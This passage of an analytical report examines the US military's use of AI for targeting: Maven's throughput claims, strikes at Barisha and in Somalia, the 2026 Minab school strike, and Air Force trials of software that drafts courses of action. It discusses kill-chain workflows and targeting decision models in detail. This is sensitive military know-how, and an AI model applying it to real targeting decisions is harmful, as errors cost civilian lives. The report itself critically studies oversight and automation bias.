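GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), based on an interview with Manson, reports the rise from 1,000 to 5,000. This matches an unnamed NGA official's claim in her book that language models made targeting five times faster, but it isn't independent confirmation because both come through Manson. It is also unclear what "processing" includes, so a target that an analyst looks at and rejects might count as much as one that a pilot bombs.

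Maven is sometimes credited with 1,000 targets an hour. That rate would add up to 24,000 a day, almost five times the highest daily figure, so it can't be routine output of the same kind. It would make more sense as a goal, a short peak or a count of smaller decisions.

If 20 people each worked an eight-hour shift and together handled 1,000 targets a day, with only one person needed per target, they could spend 9.6 minutes on each. At 5,000 targets a day, they would have just under two minutes. A faster model can make those two minutes more useful by assembling the evidence in advance, but the throughput figures don't measure whether it does, or how many of the targets were correct.

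The figure of 20 people comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS quotes an assessment that found the corps had shown it could match the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The assessment says the 2003 cell is widely considered the most efficient in American history.

An exercise is easier than a war because the organisers know what the targets are, nobody is shooting at the staff, and a mistaken strike kills no one. It is also unclear from the quoted passage whether "matching" the earlier cell meant matching its speed, volume or accuracy, or whether the 20 included the people who label training data and maintain the software. Still, the difference is a factor of 100. Even if a war required 200 people, Maven would cut staffing by nine-tenths, so the claim that it saves a lot of labour is credible.

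### The case for Maven, and the man who clicked "accept"

Supporters point to how badly the old arrangements worked. Some of the drone footage from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan went unwatched, according to CSIS. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Cukor recalled that his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and about 3% analysing it. Taken literally, that leaves about 14 minutes for analysis in an eight-hour shift, and cutting the gathering to half the shift would raise that to four hours.

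According to The Cipher Brief's review of Manson's book, Cukor and his colleagues were driven by the failure to turn collected data into an understanding of the battlefield. In 2011, for example, Palantir's older software, which had no Maven algorithms, combined records in Afghanistan and showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

This is a strong argument for putting data in one place, but a weaker one for letting a model decide what people look at. Maven does both, and its supporters usually defend them together. The case for the model is strongest where people have no list of targets to start from. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that military AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed ones that analysts have already listed.

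Some of Maven's builders also argue that it saves lives. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul that didn't use Maven killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team wrote that the civilians would still be alive if resistance to the project hadn't delayed it. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human" and that an algorithm would never have taken that shot.

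Patriot's software labelled a British Tornado as a missile, so a machine can be worse than a human in a particular case. The claim about Kabul is harder to judge. To prevent that strike, the software would have had to show that the people in view were civilians, and drawing accurate boxes around a car and several adults would not have done that. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus answers that AI can save lives by spotting civilians and warning signs that people miss, but accepts that automation's overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

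Manson also interviewed an army artillery targeter who doubted Maven at first but later changed his mind. As potential targets appeared on his screen, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". GZERO Media reports that he had little insight into why Maven had flagged them.

That could be automation bias, but if the boxes surrounded tanks in open fields, a trained soldier could confirm each one in a second and would be right to accept them all. As with the students in the block-finding experiment, the test is whether he rejected wrong detections more often than right ones. His change of mind is still concerning, because he had come to trust the boxes while seeing little of why the system drew them.

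CSIS claims that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed, staff numbers and convenience. The system itself may hold better evidence. Manson told Hendrix that every piece of data carries a tag, so reviewers could in principle trace a decision from start to finish. She added that judging the decisions would require the military to share how long people spend on each one and how many sources they use to check a target.

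### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Manson's book disclosed seven years later that Maven had played a part. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

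Barakat, a survivor, told NPR that he was on his way home with two friends from work at an olive press. They were about 300 metres from the raid when helicopters attacked. The strike killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

By his account, all three men were civilians. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

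As a detector, Maven succeeded. It found a real vehicle while people were concentrating on the compound, which is the help designers hope for when they worry about attentional tunnelling. But the detection gave no information about who was in the vehicle. A commander with troops on the ground had good reason to worry about an unexplained vehicle nearby and little time to find out more, so the detection created an urgent decision without providing the evidence needed to make it.

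If Maven had missed the men, they might have driven home safely, or someone might have noticed the vehicle a minute later and had even less time to identify it. Shabibi's account doesn't establish how the detection appeared on the screen, what else the commander knew or how long the decision took, though the unreleased review might.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Barisha is one case. In November 2026 Shabibi, working with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, tried to find a pattern in many. The analysis compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived, in December 2017, with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the results in the first three rows of this table, and the fourth follows from them:

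| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher average number of deaths per strike.

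The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is fairly weak. The rate rose from one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) to just over one in five (31 of 153). A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in four if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

The counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents that American forces have confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. The American military has confirmed five. The minimums in the new analysis add up to 104 for only four years, more than Airwars' minimum of 91 for the whole record, so the analysis must include some less well-supported reports or use revised data.

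A bigger problem is that American rules changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump had designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The White House would neither confirm nor deny the designation. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm each one did.

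Maven's poor early performance is another reason to doubt that it caused much of the rise. The operators in Somalia disconnected the first algorithms because they were useless, and Manson told Hendrix that the software remained "extremely shonky for years" after its first success. Maven could explain much of the increase only if operators relied on it heavily in 2018 and 2019, and the analysis includes no record of which strikes Maven influenced.

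According to Bot Mutiny, Shabibi's investigation acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role in civilian harm. Its main conclusion is only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support that. If Maven prevented some civilian deaths, looser rules could have hidden the benefit, but its supporters would then need other evidence of it. Palantir replied that its technology was "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply includes no figures.

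Monthly counts of strikes and deaths could help separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules. The rules changed in March 2017 and Maven arrived in December, so about nine months of the "before" period already had the looser rules. If strikes and deaths rose sharply in spring 2017, the rules are the more likely cause. If they rose only after operators started using the algorithms, Maven becomes a more plausible cause. But only the Pentagon can say which strikes began with one of Maven's yellow boxes.

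## The air campaign against Iran and the Minab school strike, 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. That day American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US Central Command was using the Maven Smart System to prepare its strikes, and officials say Maven recommended the school's site as a target. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

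### What the software did in the campaign

Officials have confirmed that they used AI but have given few details. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Cooper of Central Command praised the tools' speed, and both he and Hegseth insisted that people make the final decisions. None of these statements covers how many targets the software proposed, how it ranked them or how many people rejected.

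Anonymous sources have gone further. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating targets and ranking them by priority, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Sources also told Lyngaas that Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. Klare writes that users can ask the combined system for targets of one type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and have it rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Klare's description of these capabilities does not show which lists commanders used on 28 February.

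Claude's role is the least certain. In March a defence official said the military might use generative AI to rank targets, with people vetting the results, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026). heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets. An American senator quoted in Mehr News' *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* saw "no reason to believe" that AI was involved in targeting at all, though she wanted to know for certain. Her view is hard to reconcile with what officials have said about Maven, but it could be true of Claude.

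The reports also use the number 1,000 for different things. The Decoder's figure is for targets the software suggested. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* counts more than 1,000 "strike options", and one target can have several. American forces also struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nobody has published a comparison of the targets suggested and the targets struck, so the similar numbers don't prove that American forces bombed whatever the software suggested.

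### Minutes per target

NDTV's headline figure is 900 strikes in 12 hours, or one every 48 seconds. NDTV also reports more than 2,000 targets in the first six days. The White House said American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Hudson, writing in Foreign Policy in Focus, gives a total of 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them.

The table shows how much staff time each target could have received if people had reviewed it on the day of the strike. It assumes everyone reviews targets for eight hours a day and does no other work. The smaller team is the size of the targeting cell in the army's Maven exercises, and the larger allows for war being harder than an exercise.

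| Period | Targets struck | Per day | Staff time per target, 20 people | Staff time per target, 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.6 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Next 5 days | 1,000 | 200 | 48 minutes | 8 hours |
| Next 32 days | 11,000 | 344 | 28 minutes | 4 hours 39 minutes |

The review traditionally involves several specialists. If an intelligence analyst, an imagery specialist, a targeting officer and a lawyer each had to look at every target, and the staff were split evenly among those four roles, each specialist would have 2.4 minutes per target on the first day with a staff of 20, or 24 minutes with a staff of 200.

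These figures are probably too pessimistic for the first day, though, because planners choose the opening targets in advance. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the Minab compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers could scrutinise. People would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Targets found during the war would have had much less preparation, so the later weeks may have been harder for reviewers, even though they look easier in the table.

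The targets' long history also means that a lack of time can't fully explain what happened at Minab. If comparing a target's file with a recent satellite picture takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or one day's work for 21 analysts. A military about to fire hundreds of missiles could have spared that many analysts, but it had to assign them to the job.

### The strike and the death toll

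Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. Munitions researcher N.R. Jenzen-Jones told Stewart and Ali (*Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*) that the school and the compound seemed to have been hit at almost the same moment. But a photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* describes two strikes about 40 minutes apart, which might have been long enough for someone to see what the first missile had hit and stop the second.

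The death toll varies by source:

| Source of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, early March | 150 students |
| Iranian authorities, as reported by Fox News in March | 168 to 180 |
| Minab's prosecutor, early April | 156, including 120 students |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150, including at least 123 children |

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives a death toll of at least 175. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that it lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a pregnant teacher's unborn child. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News in March that all the figures came from the Iranian regime, and asked what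 boys would be doing at a girls' school. If the prosecutor's list is accurate, the school taught both boys and girls. His total is close to Bloomberg's and lower than most of the earlier Iranian figures, which makes deliberate inflation less likely.

### What the investigators found

By 6 March, American investigators thought U.S. forces were likely responsible, according to Stewart and Ali. Later that month, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to lead a formal investigation. The fullest account of that investigation is a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Its sources include officials directly involved in the investigation. Many later articles repeat these officials' account, so those articles add little evidence.

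The officials described a series of smaller failures. The school stood on land that had once been part of the military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 walls separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database.

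In late February 2026 the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left planners less time to finalise their targets. The Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists, including working out how each target served the operation's aims. Much of that work now took several minutes.

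The officials said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise.

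The Pentagon's civilian harm teams were another check, but Hegseth had cut them by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine without ever being mandatory. With 20 working days to prepare, one person could have spent 9.6 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and ten people could have spent 96 minutes. A review might not have saved the school, since the officials weren't sure it would have raised doubts about the site. Keeping all ten people would not have been enough by itself, because planners had also decided not to involve the team.

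UN investigators reached the harsher conclusion that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that the failure went beyond negligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another that killed 22 people in Lamerd the same day were war crimes. Their report is not binding.

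### Does any evidence tie the ranking to the mistake?

No public evidence shows that AI mistook the school for a military site. People had classified it as one years earlier, and the database was wrong before anyone opened Maven. No one has published the site's score, its position on the list, the criteria that put it there or what the reviewers saw on their screens. It isn't known whether Claude processed the entry.

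There is evidence for a narrower claim, that Maven turned the wrong entry into a recommendation and that people trusted the system to catch errors it missed. The evidence comes from anonymous officials, but they were close to the inquiry and described a failure by their own side.

In other accounts, people were to blame. Officials told the New York Times in March that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology", and Albergotti's sources said much the same. Crootof, who blames the Pentagon and not AI in the title, compares Minab with American strikes on a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and on misidentified people in Kabul in 2021. These accounts are mostly compatible with Bloomberg's. People made the original error and failed to correct it, and reliance on the software may have removed a chance to notice it.

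To show that the ranking itself mattered, investigators would have to establish that commanders would not have struck the site on the first day without it. That is doubtful, because the commanders wanted to destroy the Guard's naval forces and the database listed the site as a Guard facility. A team working from a spreadsheet could well have chosen it too. The stronger argument against Maven is that it replaced hours of staff work in which someone might have opened a target's file and looked at the photograph. It is unknown whether the earlier staff work caught errors of this kind.

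Supporters of the technology stress who is in charge. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks on Iraq in 1991, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the targeting process and AI controlling it. Joseph Votel, another retired general, favours using AI to help select targets because it can work through data much faster than people. By Deptula's test, Minab was a case of support because people had the authority to refuse the target throughout. His distinction settles who was responsible, but it doesn't help an officer judge whether an AI recommendation is right.

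After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. If it works, it is a good use of the technology, because software can reread 1,000 files without getting tired. But it can find a note like the one from 2019 only if it has access to the system that holds the note. It also gives users more reason to assume that a target without a warning is safe to strike, as some already had.

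### How an old entry could gain authority

One possible explanation for the reviewers' trust is that a current, ordered list makes old information look recent. The investigation's reported findings fit parts of this hypothesis, but nobody involved is known to have tested it.

In an invented example, a database entry reads "Guard naval facility, last confirmed 2014". In February 2026 a planner asks for naval targets, and the software returns a list on which this site is number 212, with coordinates, a recommended missile and that day's date. The rank, missile and date are new, but everything else in the row depends on the label "naval facility", which was last confirmed twelve years earlier. A reviewer who opened the original file would see the year 2014. The list doesn't show it, so the row looks just like the one above, which an analyst may have confirmed the week before.

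Ranking targets also changes what people discuss. Staff who receive a ranked list will tend to argue about whether to hit number 212 on the first day or the third, taking for granted that it is a target. Reviewers may also assume that Maven has compared each entry with all of the more than 150 data sources it draws on. The officials' account supports this second point, since some staff expected Maven to flag stale information. There is no public evidence that the site's position on the list influenced anyone.

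A formula could lower a site's priority score as its label ages. If 2% of such sites change use each year without anyone updating the database, the chance that a twelve-year-old label is still right is 0.98¹², or about 78%. Multiplying a priority score of 90 by 0.78 gives about 71. That moves the site down the list, but if planners need 1,000 targets, 71 may still be high enough to include it. Because a lower rank may only delay the bombing of a building that has become a school, it would be safer to keep any entry that nobody has confirmed for a year off the list until a person has looked at a new image.

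Paper lists can mislead in the same way, so the effect, if it exists, may have little to do with AI. To test this, researchers could give targeting staff the same outdated entry in its original file, in an unranked list and in a ranked list with today's date, and count how many ask for a new photograph in each case.

### Congress and the unpublished report

In July three members of the House introduced a bill that would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Checking the main intelligence database, which was not an AI system, would have met this requirement but would not have saved the school, because the database contained the same mistake. A recent photograph would probably have exposed the error.

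On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, held a hearing on military AI. In its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), the commission asks whether existing law is sufficient and warns that people may lose meaningful control over life-and-death decisions. The five witnesses were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, the ethicist Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston, and Anna Mysyshyn. According to Military Times's summary, the witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. Mysyshyn's remark about the approval button made the same point.

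Minab fits that warning, although the witnesses spoke several days before Bloomberg's account appeared. Reviewers could have removed the site from the list, but the 2019 note that would have given them a reason to do so was in another system. No Pentagon official was on the witness list. The department's public position remained Hegseth's assurance to the Senate that people make the decisions, which doesn't address what those people know when they approve a target.

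Pressure on the Pentagon grew after the hearing. According to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026), Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations. On 14 October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI. In February, when the war began, that office had filled three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The auditors did not link these gaps to Minab. On 2 November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions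 for lawmakers to ask the department about AI targeting and its protections for civilians.

Reports differ on how far the investigation has progressed. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had put off the final phase of its inquiry for months, according to *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Officials cited by Bloomberg said in September that the investigation had been all but complete for several months. The two accounts may be compatible, since The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes the delayed part as an intelligence review and says that investigators had already interviewed service members involved in the strike.

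In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was continuing and that there were no updates. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, so the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon describes the investigation as unfinished.

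## Air Force trials of machine-generated options

A commander who accepts a target still has to decide whether to hold off or act, and which weapon, route and support to use. Software now drafts options for these decisions too. In 2025 the US Air Force began testing such software in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, programmers spent about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

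The air force divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Each of the 2025 sprints covered one of them:

| Sprint | Task | Teams | Main official claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions towards an object are possible, permissible and desirable | Four companies, one air force team | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid answers |
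| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to an identified target | Six companies, one air force team | Answers in under ten seconds, 30 times more options |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write full courses of action | Six companies, one air force team | Up to 90% faster, with 97% of the best system's options viable |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how, in the first sprint, assessors compared the speed and accuracy of battle managers working through a scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools. The crews therefore had more practice by the time they got the tools. That practice may account for some of the gain, though it alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster.

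Deb Henley, who wrote the official accounts of all three sprints, works in Air Force public affairs. The Air Force also asked reporters not to name the companies, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that did well in one sprint did well in the next.

### Ten options in eight seconds

When an order to attack a target appeared on a battle manager's screen in DASH 2, the software produced a ranked list of weapons that could do it, often with reasons for the ranking. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that a single task might need a weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. Another participant said the process took about ten minutes without the tools.

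The size of the speed-up depends on how it is measured. Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the programme, said that staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten. The software was therefore 120 times faster to finish and produced 400 times as many options per second. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) uses the 400-fold figure. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints, put the speed-up at sixteen-fold.

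Claude's figures leave out the time a person needs to check the options. Checking ten options at one minute each would take ten minutes and still save almost six of the original 16. But Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading 300 options at ten seconds each would take a battle manager 50 minutes. Many of them may have been updates of earlier answers as the situation changed. Nobody would read them all, so in practice the options people read would depend on the ranking.

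Some of the options were also wrong. Claude said they "weren't necessarily completely viable". *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in The War Zone, reports an example from Claude in which the software proposed an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. This mistake is hard to spot on a list because the weapon exists, is within range and would suit the target on a clear day.

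Henley describes the software's accuracy as on par with that of people, which is possible because the human teams made mistakes too. But people who have spent 16 minutes building a plan probably know its weak points, while someone reading a finished plan has to find them. About 70% of the recommendations from one company's software were valid, and the Air Force estimated that changing a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. In a list of 300 options, that change would cut the number of bad ones from about 90 to fewer than 30.

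### 97% against 48%

The task in DASH 3 was to produce complete courses of action. If a bomber can approach a target from several directions, for example, each route carries different risks and needs different refuelling, intelligence and protection from air defences. American, Canadian and British operators worked on problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting navy vessel.

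Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes Ohlund's summary that the software was up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and that 97% of the best system's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard. Ohlund also said the systems could produce a course of action in under a minute. A 90% cut from 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes, so the two speed figures may describe different systems or tasks.

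In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their normal training, under time pressure, and made them work with unclassified substitutes for the networks they knew. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which he said the software retained but people forgot or misremembered under stress.

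The company behind the 97% system had standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. This preparation was legitimate, but new information in a war is messy, and someone would have to prepare it during the fighting. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

Weather had caused one of the errors that Claude described after DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include it. Organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% figure is therefore not evidence that the developers had fixed the problem with infrared weapons and cloud.

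The air force's published account also leaves out how many options each percentage is based on, who judged them and whether the judges knew which options came from software. It gives no results for the weaker systems, which matters because the best of several scores is partly luck. Suppose seven systems are equally good, 85% of their options are viable, and judges score 20 options from each. Luck would raise the top score to about 95% on average, and comparing that score with the average for people would exaggerate the difference. But this kind of luck can't explain a gap as large as 97% against 48% unless the samples were tiny.

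The most important result missing from the trials is whether commanders chose better plans with the machine's help. If a human team produces three options, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, there is an 86% chance that at least one is. A commander who can recognise a viable plan would therefore usually have had one to choose, even from the human teams. A commander who can't would pick a viable one 48% of the time from the human options and 97% of the time from the machine's. The software is much more useful to people who can't judge its output, but they are also the least able to notice when it fails.

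### How one list feeds the next

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in an experiment called MASH, for Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes the sequence. The first program recommends possible actions against a target. The second ranks the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out each action. The third works down the list of action and capability pairs one at a time, adding the support each pair needs.

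Suppose the target is a radar station. The first program proposes destroying it or jamming it. The second ranks a cruise missile above a bomber for destroying it, and one jamming aircraft above another. The third adds tankers, escorts and timings. The second and third programs work only on the actions they receive, so nobody later in the process will consider flying around the radar unless the first program proposed it.

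Mistakes can also pass from one program to the next, much as wrong labels in Maven can carry through into a language model's summary. Three different companies may have written the three programs, so the person reading the plan may have trouble telling which program went wrong.

Captain Adam Sochia, who took part, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. The team had also gained a week's practice. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, analysts were still working on the data, but Ohlund said early trends matched those of the previous sprints.

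The Air Force ran another sprint in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes the tools as recommending actions against targets and generating rapid courses of action. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports results on cooperation between the services and a way of buying software from competing companies, but gives no figures for speed or viability.

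### What makes an option look ready

Ohlund wants computers to consider every possible effect so that staff can give commanders "the highest quality menu of decisions". An option on such a menu has several advantages over an idea that someone raises in the room. Its routes, timings and support are already worked out, and it uses forces that are available now. The menu lists the fuel and weapons it would use and the risk it carries, so a commander can compare it with the other options. If it is at the top, it also appears better than the options below it.

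A list of machine-generated options can also widen a person's choices. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he wanted to investigate something, he automatically thought of a particular reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems.

That is a good reason to give him the tool, but it also makes the tool's suggestions hard for him to check. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the air force's battle-management programmes, recommends starting with narrow uses because people have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like. The sprints instead moved towards problems that cover air, sea, space and cyberspace at once.

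Some choices are hard to present in a list of options. The DASH 2 task was to find the best weapon to destroy an identified target, so whether to destroy it was outside the task. Software can propose gentler actions if its designers ask for them. DASH 1 covered rescue and resupply, and one DASH 3 problem was to gather intelligence on a strange electromagnetic signal. Waiting is harder to present because it has no aircraft, route or weapon to display, and its main benefit is information that nobody has yet. The scores omit aims such as keeping a local ally's support or leaving an enemy room to back down, unless someone has found a way to put a number on them.

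Suppose a unit thinks a truck near a village is a rocket launcher, and its software scores three options from 0 to 1 on how likely they are to stop the launcher, how quickly they can start and how little they cost. The criteria have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The designers then add a fourth criterion, the chance to correct a mistake, with a weight of 0.3, and shrink the other weights in proportion.

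| Option | Stops launcher | Speed | Low cost | Score | Chance to correct a mistake | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.0 | 0.55 |
| Jet | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| Drone to keep watch | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The new criterion reverses the order. Artillery falls from first to last because nobody can call back a shell once it is fired, and the jet does a little better because its pilot might see the mistake in time. Artillery stays on top if the criterion's weight is below about 0.19, the jet leads between 0.19 and 0.24, and the drone leads above that.

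A weighted score still can't show when watching is the right choice, because that depends on how likely the truck is to be a launcher. Let p be that chance. Suppose that a launcher would kill ten people if it fired, and that striking an innocent truck would kill five. Watching for ten minutes would settle what the truck is, but a real launcher has a 15% chance of firing in that time. If strikes always work, striking now costs an average of 5(1 − p) lives and watching first costs 0.15 × 10 × p, or 1.5p. Watching is better when

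1.5p < 5(1 − p)

which holds whenever p is below about 77%. If the unit is 70% sure, it should watch, and if it is 90% sure, it should fire. A program that receives the truck as an "identified target" has in effect set p to 100%, and on that assumption waiting never pays.

### The pull of the first row

A starting point can influence people's later judgments, an effect called anchoring. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, so the number affected people's answers even though they knew it came from a wheel.

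The order of a ranked list itself affects what people choose. In *In Google We Trust*, Pan and colleagues (2007) secretly rearranged Google's search results for a group of students and tracked their eye movements. The students still tended to choose links near the top, even when their summaries were less relevant. Trusting the order was sensible because Google's ranking is usually good, but it made the students slow to notice when it was bad.

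Neither experiment involved soldiers or dangerous choices, and a commander would study three plans more carefully than a student studies ten links. But a first option could still act as an anchor. If it starts in six minutes, a plan that takes half an hour looks slow, though the same plan might look quick to someone who had first asked how long the commander could wait.

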